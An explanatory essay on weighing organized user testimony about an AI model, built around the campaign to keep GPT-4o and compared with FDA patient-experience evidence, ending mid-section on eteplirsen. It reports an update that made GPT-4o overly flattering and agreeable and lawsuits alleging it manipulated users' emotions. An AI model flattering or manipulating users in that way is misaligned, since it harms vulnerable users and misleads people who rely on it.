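# How AI developers should weigh organized user testimony about a model's benefits and harms

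## What is organized user testimony, and how did it reach AI developers?

In January 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to keep offering GPT-4o, one of the AI models that generate replies in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Paying users could still choose it alongside newer models. Thousands of people who wanted OpenAI to keep it had posted that it had comforted them, helped them work or helped them through an illness. Meanwhile, several families had sued OpenAI over harm that they blamed on ChatGPT. Drug regulators have dealt with such evidence for decades, but AI developers are new to it.

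Organized user testimony means first-person accounts of a product's effects that a group with a shared aim gathers or promotes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote in August 2025 that GPT-4o had "helped me through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods" of life. That post is testimony, and it would become organized testimony if a campaigner filed it in an online archive with a thousand others and sent OpenAI the link. Organizing affects which accounts a company sees, but it does not make an account false.

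In a systematic study, researchers choose the participants, measures and analysis by a stated method. They might select 2,000 ChatGPT accounts at random and ask each account holder the same ten questions about sleep and loneliness.

The random draw is meant to limit self-selection. People decide for themselves whether to post, sign or answer, so those who speak may differ from those who keep quiet. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a model at night for company. Twenty feel it saved them, twenty feel it made them worse, and 960 notice little effect either way. A campaign can collect the twenty grateful accounts, and a support group can collect the twenty bitter ones. Every account may be honest, but someone who reads only one collection will badly misjudge the model, and even reading both won't reveal the experiences of the other 960 people.

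Confounding is a different problem, in which some other factor produces what looks like an effect of the product. For example, a man loses his job, then starts staying up late talking to a chatbot and sleeping badly. The lost job may explain both the late chats and the poor sleep.

A randomized trial deals with confounding by assigning people to groups at random. Researchers might toss a coin for each of 400 volunteers to decide whether they get a warm, chatty model or a businesslike one, then compare loneliness scores a month later. People who lose their jobs will be split about equally between the groups, so a clear difference in scores is probably due to the model. Trials also have limits. Researchers can't randomly assign someone a two-year friendship, and a harm that affects one user in 50,000 will almost certainly not appear among 400.

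### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It could handle speech and images as well as text, and in demonstrations it laughed at jokes and let people interrupt it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, marked the day by posting a single word, "her", according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign to save GPT-4o by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). That is the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice, and campaigners later cited the post as proof that OpenAI had invited attachment. The model remained ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI issued an update that made GPT-4o flatter and agree with users too much, then withdrew it within days.

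When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o away from most users the same day, without warning. Many users complained on Reddit and X, some because the change had broken their working routines and others because they felt that they had lost someone. Within three days Altman had promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. Altman also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on for their work. According to 量子位, GPT-4o's return is the campaign's only success so far.

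The next dispute concerned routing, the automatic switching of a conversation to a model other than the one the user chose. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that sensitive conversations would go to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Late that month, users began to notice replies that did not sound like GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics". The system switched models message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

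Routing complicates the testimony. Someone who describes how GPT-4o helped or harmed them one night in November 2025 may have been talking to GPT-5 for part of the conversation. Because of the April update and the September routing, an account of GPT-4o is much more useful if it includes a date, and more useful still if it includes a saved transcript.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, writing that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Campaigners considered the percentage misleading. In a press release of 10 February, the #keep4o community (2026) argued that OpenAI had divided by some 800 million users, most of them on free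 accounts that could not select GPT-4o. In the petition *Save GPT-4o*, supporters added that automatic switching had pushed people off the model. If OpenAI did divide by 800 million, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, but its notice does not give the total, so outsiders cannot determine which figure is right.

By this time the testimony was far better organized than in August, when it was mostly scattered posts under a hashtag. The campaign now had a press address, a community-led survey of users and an archive, the 4o Resonance Library, with more than 1,070 first-person accounts of benefit. Supporters mailed handwritten letters to San Francisco. When Altman appeared on a live podcast in early February, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in.

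OpenAI still retired the model on schedule, and the campaign continued. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters, with paper cranes and printed messages from users. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI and selected journalists and researchers a "case file" that asked for GPT-4o's return or, failing that, a paid "legacy tier" with a daily usage limit. In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model independently, or at least a promise that OpenAI would not delete them. A long-standing supporter proposed a similar plan on 7 October. By then the demands had shrunk considerably, and support for them was uneven. On 11 October the main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while *Save GPT-4o*, which asks for the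 weights, had 472. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded.

Software developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs call a model directly, and some devoted users used it to build their own versions of their old companion. OpenAI is closing this route too. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it will shut down the last two dated versions of the main model on 14 January 2027. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5.

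### What the posts contain

Two researchers have studied what the campaigners wrote. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read every post and marked it for ten kinds of dependence or attachment. About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, such as calling the model a friend. About 13% showed practical dependence, such as a creative business that relied on it, and 6% showed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten categories. The two headings are less distinct than the percentages suggest, because Lai's codebook lists one-sided emotional bonding under practical ("instrumental") dependence.

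These are all shares of posts, not of people. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the sample. One account wrote 79 posts, while more than half posted only once.

Lai also examined what turned private loss into collective protest. The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share rose to 51.6% where the writer used words such as "forced". The language of grief and friendship showed no comparable rise. Lai treats the pattern as an association, and the 51.6% figure as tentative because it comes from just 31 posts.

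The campaign's February press release went much further than Lai's findings. It said that Lai had established a "neurological" bereavement and proved the revolt mathematically predictable, and that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai measured nothing neurological, and because every post in the sample already carried the campaign's hashtag, the data cannot show who is more likely to join.

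Wu studied a much larger collection in much less detail. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts by written rules, and 57,419 were clear enough to classify. About 40% of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to changes in it. The most common reason was trust and a continuing relationship (37% of posts with a reason), followed by the model's way of responding (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equal substitute (28%). A post could count towards two reasons.

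Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a demand. The most common, in about 46% of those posts, was for OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions. Demands to restore or maintain access appeared in 42%, and demands for compensation or other redress in barely 1%. Much of the anger concerned the company's conduct, which it could have changed without keeping the model, so a developer who attributed the whole campaign to grief over the model would have misread it.

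It is too early to say how accurate the sorting was. So far Wu has checked only the reasons, not yet the themes or demands, by comparing five language models with one human reader on 200 posts. Agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The campaign's case file contains another count, from a collection of the same size and dates. Trust in the relationship ranks first in both, with 4,951 posts in the case file and 8,403 in Wu's count. The two counts appear to cover the same posts but used different sorting rules, which accounts for the difference.

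Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, illustrates how much the results depend on whose posts a researcher reads. Among 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, Naito found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Lai's figure for English posts over a slightly longer period is 27%, and Wu's, taken over all classifiable posts, works out to about 15%. Differing definitions explain some of the variation, and none of these figures is a share of GPT-4o's users. As Wu notes, people chose to post, chose the hashtag and chose which reasons to give in public. The studies help identify the kinds of value and grievance that exist, but OpenAI would need other evidence to learn how common they are.

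### Four claims in one campaign

Campaigners make at least four claims about GPT-4o, often in the same paragraph: "it helped me", "it helps people like me", "removing it hurts us" and "we have a right to keep it". Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and a developer can accept one and reject another.

When a user says "it helped me" and means that the model comforted them, their own word is about as good as evidence gets. Health claims are harder to verify. The February press release includes a caregiver who had irritable bowel syndrome for five years and whose symptoms vanished after two weeks with GPT-4o. The caregiver is the best witness to the symptoms and their timing, but not to what caused the improvement. The illness comes and goes, and people tend to try new things when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. A doctor's notes or a diary begun before the caregiver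 used the model would help. Stronger evidence would be symptoms that repeatedly return when a user loses the model and fade when they get it back. OpenAI's removal and restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 put some users through roughly that sequence, but they all knew which model they had, and expectation alone can shift symptoms.

The claim "It helps people like me" is about a group. In the petition *Open Source GPT-4o*, campaigners describe the model as a lifeline for neurodivergent users, a term that covers autistic people and others whose minds work differently from the norm. Individual success stories can't establish this claim, however many there are, because autistic users whom GPT-4o didn't help have no reason to write to an archive of successes. Testing it requires a sample of autistic users chosen regardless of their opinion of GPT-4o, and a comparison with another model, a human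 helpline, or no chatbot. The campaign's survey addresses this claim, but its respondents also volunteered.

The claim "removing it hurts us" is about something the company does rather than about the model. It could be true even if the model did its users little good, and false if the model helped them a lot but they adapted to losing it within a week. To test it, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after the removal, compare them with similar people who lost nothing, and continue long enough to distinguish a bad fortnight from lasting damage. Expert opinion is a weaker substitute. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. That is an informed judgement about what can happen, without an estimate of how often. How the company removes the model may also matter, if Lai is right that a sense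 of compulsion adds to the protest.

The claim "we have a right to keep it" depends on promises, contracts and law, so no study of users' wellbeing could prove it. The #keep4o community says Altman declared in an October 2025 livestream that there were "no plans to sunset 4o", and it also points to an earlier pledge of plenty of notice. The relevant evidence is the recording and the subscription terms. A promise of notice would bind OpenAI just as much even if a trial found that GPT-4o did nobody any good. Many campaigners seem to treat the right as separate from the model's benefits, since about a third of the posts in Wu's collection that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason.

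*Open Source GPT-4o* argues that the model served as assistive technology under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the main US law against disability discrimination, and urges supporters to file complaints with the Justice Department. This legal argument requires proof that the model helped disabled people, the "it helps people like me" claim, as well as a reading of the statute.

In a single sentence, the press release moves from an empirical claim about a group of users to a claim about ownership. It describes GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" for thousands of users and concludes that the model "is a public utility, not just a private asset". The first claim might be right, but the second would need a separate argument even if every user had benefited.

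### Testimony of harm

People who say that a model hurt them or their relatives also organize. Families began to sue OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed together in November, alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位. Support groups gather accounts from people who believe that a chatbot fed a delusion or deepened a crisis, and lawyers decide which cases to bring and how to present them. The people who come forward are self-selected, as they are under a hashtag, and their claims have the same structure. "It harmed my son" requires records of one person's life, "it harms teenagers" requires a sample and a comparison, "leaving it available hurts people" requires a forecast of what withdrawal would change, and "the company owes us damages" requires a legal argument. Unlike petitioners, plaintiffs can get a court to order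 the company to hand over the transcripts.

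## How do drug regulators turn patients' experience into evidence?

When first-person accounts like those of GPT-4o's users concern an illness, US law calls them patient experience data. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as amended in 2017, defines these as data intended to provide information about patients' experiences with a disease or condition. Anyone may collect them, including patients, relatives, carers, advocacy groups, researchers and drug companies. They may describe the physical, psychological and social effects of the disease, a treatment for it or a clinical study on patients' lives, and which treatments patients would prefer.

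The definition sets no standard of quality. It covers both a symptom diary from a large trial and a folder of letters that an advocacy group gathered from its most devoted members. The Act gives three duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States. For each drug it approves, the FDA must publish a brief statement about any patient experience data it reviewed. It must also issue guidance on how to collect such data, and it must report in 2021, 2026 and 2031 on how it has used them. None of these duties requires the FDA to give patients' accounts any particular weight.

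The FDA has addressed the quality of evidence from patients' experience in four nonbinding guidance documents. They follow a researcher's steps in order: decide whom to ask, find out what matters to those people, build a way to measure it, and turn the measurements into a result a trial can test. Suppose a company is developing a pill for a skin disease that causes severe itching.

### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

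The first document, the FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2020), starts with the target population, the people whose experience the researchers want to learn about. The company might be interested in everyone with the skin disease, or only in adults whom creams haven't helped. Those groups may want different things. In the FDA's own example, people diagnosed with Parkinson's disease within the past five years may hold different views from people who have lived with it for more than ten.

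Researchers then need a sampling frame, which is a list of the people in that population. The FDA imagines a list of 100,000 Americans with Parkinson's disease, from which a random number generator picks 2,000. If all 2,000 answer and 30% call tremor their worst symptom, the share among all 100,000 is very likely to be between 28% and 32%. Researchers could not draw the same conclusion from a survey of 20,000 volunteers.

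Researchers rarely have a complete list of patients to sample from. AI companies can sample more easily because they have records of their account holders, although those records leave out people who use a model without an account. Even a random sample can be skewed if many people don't reply, so the FDA asks researchers to report how many answers are missing and why.

Many common methods of gathering patients' experience don't select patients at random. The FDA classes the patients who travel to its public meetings as a convenience sample and warns that findings from such a sample may not apply to other patients. It gives the same warning about volunteers in clinical trials. Random assignment determines which volunteers get the drug, but it doesn't affect who volunteers. A trial could show that a drug relieved itching in its participants and still leave doubt about whether it would help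 older or sicker people who didn't take part.

The FDA considers social media posts useful at an early stage, for example to suggest topics for interviews. It also warns that the people who post are self-selected, that researchers usually can't verify their diagnoses, and that members of an online community may differ in unknown ways from patients outside it.

The FDA wants patients to speak for themselves wherever possible. Studies have repeatedly found that patients and the people around them disagree, often markedly, about how severe and frequent the patients' symptoms are.

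The second document, the FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2022), covers what to ask patients. Researchers often begin with open-ended interviews or with focus groups of five to ten people, because they don't yet know which topics are important. They can stop when further interviews bring up nothing new, a point known as saturation. Interviews about the skin disease might reveal that broken sleep troubles people more than the itching. A dermatologist who only measured patches of red skin would miss this. A survey can then establish how common that experience is.

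Poorly worded questions can make patients' answers unreliable. The FDA gives the example of an interviewer who asks people with narrowed arteries, "Wouldn't you consider it most important to improve your walking distance". This wording suggests the answer, so the FDA would instead have the interviewer ask how the disease affects patients and what they would like treatment to improve. A question about how "embarrassed and self-conscious" someone has felt combines two feelings, so nobody can tell which one the answer describes.

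Question order also matters, because an earlier question can change the answers to later ones. If an AI company asked users ten questions about losing a favourite model and then asked about their general mood, it would probably get gloomier answers about mood than if it had asked about mood first.

### From an answer to a trial result

A trial needs numbers that researchers can compare between groups. The third document, the FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), covers the four types of clinical outcome assessment, which are standard ways of measuring how a patient feels or functions. Patients can report the outcome themselves, for instance by rating their worst itch in the past 24 hours from 0 to 10. A clinician can rate it using professional judgement, or an observer such as a parent can record what they see in daily life. The patient can also perform a set task, such as walking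 as far as possible in six minutes.

The FDA discourages reports in which someone else answers as though they were the patient. A parent can't report how badly a baby itches but can record how often the baby scratches. The same caution applies to a mother's account of her son's conversations with a chatbot. She may know exactly when he stopped seeing his friends, but she can report less reliably what he felt during those conversations.

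Before a company relies on a measure, the FDA expects it to argue that the measure is "fit-for-purpose", meaning that there is enough evidence to support this particular use with these particular patients. The argument normally has eight parts:

- This type of measure suits what the company wants to assess.
- It covers all the important parts of the thing it is meant to measure.
- Staff administer it properly.
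- Patients understand the questions as the designers intended.
- The scoring method makes sense.
- Other influences, such as fatigue or poor memory, don't distort the scores too much.
- Measurement error is small enough.
- The scores correspond to something that matters in patients' lives.

The FDA wants more evidence for the more doubtful parts. Researchers can check whether patients understand the questions by asking them to explain how they interpreted each one. They can also check measurement error by giving the itch scale twice to people whose condition hasn't changed and comparing the scores.

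Small changes to a question's wording can undo this work. Asking about the past week instead of the past day may produce different scores, and may in effect create a new measure. The FDA therefore generally prefers existing measures with a track record and advises against using a new one for the first time in the decisive trial.

An AI developer could likewise start from an existing loneliness scale, but it would have to test the scale on its own users. Two people who talk to a chatbot every night may give different answers when asked whether they lack anyone to talk to, because one counts the chatbot as "anyone" and the other counts only people.

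The fourth document, the FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023), was still a draft in July 2026. It deals with endpoints. An endpoint is the exact quantity that researchers will analyse, including when and how they measure it. For the itch pill, it might be each patient's average itch score over the seven days before a visit in week 12. Researchers could instead use the same scores to measure the time until the itching stops. The choice of endpoint should reflect what patients said earlier. If they could live with an average day but dreaded the worst one, the weekly average would be a poor endpoint, even if the itch scale were excellent.

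As the FDA notes, a statistically significant result may still be too small to matter to patients. Suppose the trial has 2,000 people in each group, and the pill lowers itch scores by 0.3 points more than a placebo, a dummy pill. In a trial that large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose also that patients say they need a drop of about three points to feel better. The average difference is far smaller than that, but the pill may still have helped some patients, for example by lowering scores three points for one in ten and doing nothing for the rest. Researchers can check by comparing how many people in each group improved by at least three points.

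### Weighing benefits against risks

The FDA may approve a drug only if there is substantial evidence that it works and its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency explains how it makes that judgement in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Reviewers fill in a grid with four rows, each setting out the evidence and its uncertainties, then the reviewers' conclusions and reasons.

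The first row covers how serious the condition is, how it progresses and which of its effects matter most to the people who have it. Patients are well placed to describe much of this. Without them, reviewers might never learn, for example, that itching keeps people awake.

The second row covers existing treatments. Patients can say that the available creams are messy or that they gave up on them, but trials are needed to show how well the creams work in general. The FDA accepts more risk when people with a serious disease have no good alternative, and less when safer treatments exist or when the drug is for healthy people.

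The third row covers benefit. Reviewers consider how large the effect is, how long it lasts, and whether some patients gain much more than others. Most of this evidence comes from trials, but patients helped the company choose an endpoint worth improving, and they reported the itch scores themselves.

The fourth row covers risk and how to manage it. Reviewers ask how severe, likely and reversible each harm is, how sure they can be that the drug causes it, and whether precautions would work. Patients can describe side effects in a trial diary or, after approval, in spontaneous reports. They can also say whether they would accept the burden of a precaution such as a monthly blood test.

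Reviewers then reach an overall conclusion without a formula, in what the FDA calls "a qualitative, subjective judgment". The judgment is about the intended patients as a whole, and the FDA says it would refuse a drug that did more harm than good overall, even if some patients benefited and wanted access. That could happen if the risks were serious, most people gained little, and doctors had no way to identify the few who would gain a lot.

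The answer may change if doctors can identify those few, if a lower dose is safer, or if patients can tell early on whether the drug is helping and stop if it isn't. So when a drug looks bad on average, sincere testimony from people it helped is still useful, because it suggests there may be a group worth looking for.

Sometimes the assessment extends beyond patients. With opioid painkillers, the FDA also counts the harm to other people who get hold of the drug.

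### How much risk would patients accept?

Reviewers can learn what a drug does from the four rows, but they also need to know how patients would weigh its benefits against its risks. A patient preference study addresses this by estimating how much people value one result compared with another, whereas an outcome measure records how they feel.

In a common design, called a discrete choice experiment, researchers ask patients to choose repeatedly between two imaginary treatments. Treatment A might give six extra undisturbed nights a month and cause a serious infection in 12 of every 1,000 users each year. Treatment B might give three extra nights and cause two infections. From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature counts. Suppose, to invent some simple numbers, that the average patient's choices fit this rule:

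value = 0.3 × extra nights a month − 0.2 × extra infections per 1,000 users a year

Treatment A is then worth 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6, and treatment B is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the average patient would choose B. The rule also gives the highest risk the average patient would accept for any benefit. Six extra nights are worth 1.8, and 1.8 ÷ 0.2 = 9, so the limit is nine extra infections per 1,000 users a year. For two extra nights, the limit is three.

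Suppose a trial of the itch pill finds four extra infections per 1,000 users a year. The pill is well within the limit if the trial also finds six extra nights of sleep, but over the limit if it finds only two, even though patients' preferences are the same in both cases.

Averages can hide disagreement here too. If half of the patients would accept up to 16 infections for those six nights and the other half only two, the average limit would still be nine. But at four infections, only the first half would want the pill.

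The FDA considers patient preference studies most useful when patients' views vary widely. They also help when the risks are serious or uncertain compared with the benefits, and when patients and health professionals are likely to disagree about which benefits matter most. The agency wants researchers to fix their methods in advance and recruit a broad, representative sample. Even an excellent study cannot replace substantial evidence that the drug works.

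Regulators are now trying to agree on common methods. In February 2026, the FDA issued E22, a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies set shared technical standards. According to the FDA's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the draft covers when to use preference studies, how to design, run and analyse them, and how to submit the results.

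In the itch example, only patients can say how many infections a night's sleep is worth. But the six nights and the four infections have to come from a controlled comparison with similar people who didn't take the pill. The comparison may rely on participants' own reports, since they know best how they slept, but it is still needed because they can't know how they would have slept without the pill.

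Similarly, only GPT-4o's users can say whether they value company at night more than help with work, and what risk of dependence they would accept in return. But their testimony about acceptable risk has limits. Researchers tell participants in a preference study how large the risk is, whereas someone who posts that a model is "worth the risk" may be assuming a risk of any size. An adult's willingness to accept a risk also doesn't show that it is acceptable for a 14-year-old.

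### What reviewers do in practice

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton carried out the July 2026 assessment for the FDA. It interviewed 101 of the agency's review staff in 27 focus groups and searched the documents for 800 submissions that the FDA approved between February 2021 and December 2025. These included all 315 applications for new drugs, most of which had an active ingredient that the agency had never approved before.

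About 73% of the reviews of new drugs mentioned patient experience data, up from 68% in the previous assessment. The share varied by disease. All nine reviews of new psychiatric drugs mentioned such data, compared with 10 of 37 reviews of drugs for infections, where a laboratory test can often show whether the treatment worked. There is no laboratory test for loneliness, so an AI model's emotional effects are more like the psychiatric cases.

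Only about 13% of the reviews of new drugs cited any patient experience data from outside the company applying to sell the drug. Most of the outside data came from summaries of meetings with patients and other interested groups. The companies mainly supplied patient-reported outcomes, and only three reviews mentioned a company's preference study. Reviewers therefore see mostly what the company chose to measure. They can at least question it because they work for a separate agency, whereas an AI developer that assesses its own model both collects the evidence and judges it.

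The reviewers complained that some companies sent large volumes of data without explaining what they were for. Since 2019 the FDA has asked companies to list their patient experience data and say where to find them, but few do. Reviewers said they can overlook relevant material among thousands of pages. They also described poorly designed interviews, samples that were too small, unreliable questionnaires and no proper plan for missing answers. Some companies received the agency's advice on what to ask patients but didn't submit their interview guides, so reviewers couldn't check whether they had followed it.

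Another complaint was that the data may over-represent highly engaged patients and under-represent children, older people, people with severe disease and those who struggle to understand health information. Reviewers said they saw such gaps only occasionally. Still, the problem persists even with written sampling advice and professional researchers, so it is likely to be worse in a petition or a hashtag campaign.

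A mention in a review doesn't show that the data influenced the decision. A reviewer might note a quality-of-life score in one line and approve the drug because of a blood test. Booz Allen examined only approved submissions, so it could not compare them with refusals or see whether patients' accounts had ever changed a decision. Agency staff said that the data do inform their benefit-risk assessments, but the firm lacked the resources to interview companies or patients this time. The evidence of influence is therefore largely employees' testimony about their own work, which deserves the same caution as other first-person testimony.

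But a count of mentions can understate patients' influence. Patients may persuade a company and the FDA to choose a different endpoint years before the company applies for approval, and the final review may never mention those conversations.

Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2021) found that patients' reports tended to be central to an FDA decision when they were a trial's main endpoint, and that reviewers used other accounts as background. Companies and patients told the firm that they didn't know what the FDA did with their data. The firm recommended that reviewers publish whether each kind of data served as background, entered the risk-benefit analysis, was a factor in the decision or went unused, and explain why any went unused. An AI company could do the same with the testimony it receives, with little effort.

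The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, has put more emphasis on giving patients a formal role. Patients' representatives are full members of several of its scientific committees, including those for rare-disease medicines and drug safety. The committee that recommends whether to approve a drug has traditionally had no patient members, but it can consult patients about particular drugs. In the United States, by contrast, any member of the public can address an FDA advisory committee in an open public hearing. Unlike a survey respondent, a patient who sits on a committee can question the evidence as it arrives. But one or two members can't show how widely opinions differ among thousands of patients, so European regulators need surveys and preference studies as much as American regulators do.

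## What happened when patients pleaded for a drug?

Open public hearings are drug regulation's closest equivalent to a hashtag campaign. Speakers volunteer and get a few minutes each to address an advisory committee before it votes on a drug, and nobody checks whether they resemble other patients. The committee's recommendation isn't binding, but Leah Rand, who studies drug regulation at Harvard Medical School, said in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings* that the FDA had followed its committees' recommendations in 262 of 298 cases between 2010 and 2021.

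### Who speaks, and for which side

Rand and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 161 committee meetings from 2015 to 2023 and found 1,481 testimonies by 1,217 people. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* gives the main results. Patients and their relatives gave 48% of the testimonies and clinicians 21%. Of all speakers, 82% supported approval. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, often from a trial, the figure was 99%. Public health advocates, who come from bodies such as Public Citizen that don't represent a particular disease, were the only group in which most testimonies (about 72%) did not favour approval.

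The 99% looks like overwhelming evidence that the drugs worked. But a useless drug would probably get nearly the same score.

Suppose a company tests a useless drug for a disease that progresses quickly in some people and slowly in others. By the time of the hearing, many of the patients who declined quickly will have stopped taking the drug, become too ill to travel or died. Those who declined slowly are still taking it, and they may well credit the drug for their slow decline. They compare their health with what a doctor predicted, because nobody can show them how they would have done without treatment.

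The speakers' motives also favor positive testimony. Patients who are doing well on a drug may lose it if the FDA rejects it, while patients it failed gain little by flying to Maryland to oppose approval. Even patients who aren't sure the drug works may want the chance to keep taking it. Companies often pay for the trip, which few patients could afford otherwise, but they have no reason to fly in someone who will criticize the drug. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that 44% of patients and relatives disclosed a conflict of interest, mostly for travel.

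Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, gave a real example in a 2016 memo. In the 1990s, surgeons treated severe chest pain by using a laser to burn channels through the heart muscle. Patients reported marked relief, sometimes for more than a year, and could exercise longer on a treadmill. Some cardiologists thought the improvement was too large and lasted too long to be a placebo effect. Later trials found that the laser worked no better than a sham procedure. In the studies of the original operation, 6.8% of laser patients died within 30 days, compared with 0.8% of untreated patients.

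If 99% of experienced speakers would support a drug whether it was good or useless, that figure can't help a committee tell which it is.

### Who pays

In Rand's study, 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, usually money from the drug's maker to them or their organization. The true share may be higher, because the FDA encourages but doesn't require disclosure. Speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug.

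*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 earlier studies, found a stronger link. Speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. An odds ratio of 3 means triple the odds, not triple the probability. If 80 of every 100 speakers without a conflict supported a drug, their odds of support would be 4 to 1. Tripling those odds gives 12 to 1, or about 92 of every 100 speakers with a conflict.

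Neither result shows that money changed what anyone said, since companies may pay for people who already like the drug. Either way, a committee trying to learn about patients in general hears more from the satisfied ones.

Some patients sit on the committee itself. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. Representatives often failed to mention these ties at the meeting. The ties were especially common on the committee for nervous system drugs, which handled the first two cases below. Its consumer representative had a tie to a group funded by drug companies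 at 89% of its meetings in the study. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

Rand and colleagues also didn't measure whether public speakers influenced votes or FDA decisions. Committees and officials see much other evidence, so a favourable vote after favourable testimony is weak evidence that the testimony influenced it. Four well-documented disputes offer more detail, but they became famous because they were unusual, so we can't tell from them how often testimony matters.

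### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease have muscles that make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of movement. Most can't walk by 18, and they usually die in their teens, twenties or thirties. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta, is meant to help muscle cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin in the roughly 13% of patients with a suitable mutation.

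Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. For 24 weeks eight took the drug and four took a placebo, and then all 12 took the drug. After 24 weeks the two groups did not differ in how far they could walk in six minutes. Sarepta got a positive result only by excluding two boys on the drug who had become unable to walk soon after the trial began. A 2013 article and a company press release reported a remarkable rise in dystrophin, but FDA staff later judged that finding unreliable. By then the news had spread among families, and Sarepta argued that they would no longer accept a placebo trial. Instead, it compared its 12 boys with 13 untreated boys from Italian and Belgian patient registries.

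The publicity therefore did harm both by raising the hopes that families brought to the hearing and by helping to prevent the trial that could have shown whether those hopes were justified.

The hearing took place on 25 April 2016. In *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug*, Brennan (2016) described hundreds of supporters in the room and 52 public speakers, nearly all in favour. Ten of the 12 boys in the trial testified, and someone spoke for an eleventh. One boy, who had needed a wheelchair at his old school, said he no longer needed one at his new school. In one video, a boy who had once struggled to climb into a minivan jumped up into the seat. In another, a boy threw a football with ease.

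The FDA had years of test results for the same boys. Its reviewers found none who had consistently improved on the formal tests of walking, running, rising from the floor and general movement. Unger wrote that all the boys had declined, some moderately and some severely.

The families' accounts could differ from the test results without anyone lying or being confused. A video might show a boy at one good moment, while researchers tested him over years. A new school may have shorter corridors. The tests may also have missed something the families cared about. Chiadi Onyike, a psychiatrist on the committee, regretted that the study had not captured the kind of experience they described. But eteplirsen's supporters were making a claim about physical strength, and the tests were better evidence on that. The tests also make this case especially useful, because most collections of testimony come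 without any measurements of the people who testified.

The committee voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the trial did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. It then voted 7–6 that the dystrophin results did not justify accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign, such as a laboratory measurement, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

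Members explained their votes, so part of the testimony's influence is on record. The three who thought the drug had been shown to work said that the study results matched what they had heard from the public. One of the six who favoured accelerated approval was troubled that nobody knew how much dystrophin was enough, but was impressed by the patients' observations. Two members said that the testimony suggested the drug worked, but that the wording of the question had forced them to vote no. Benjamin Dupree, a patient representative who has Duchenne himself, was among those who could not reconcile the testimony with the data.

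### The approval and the argument behind it

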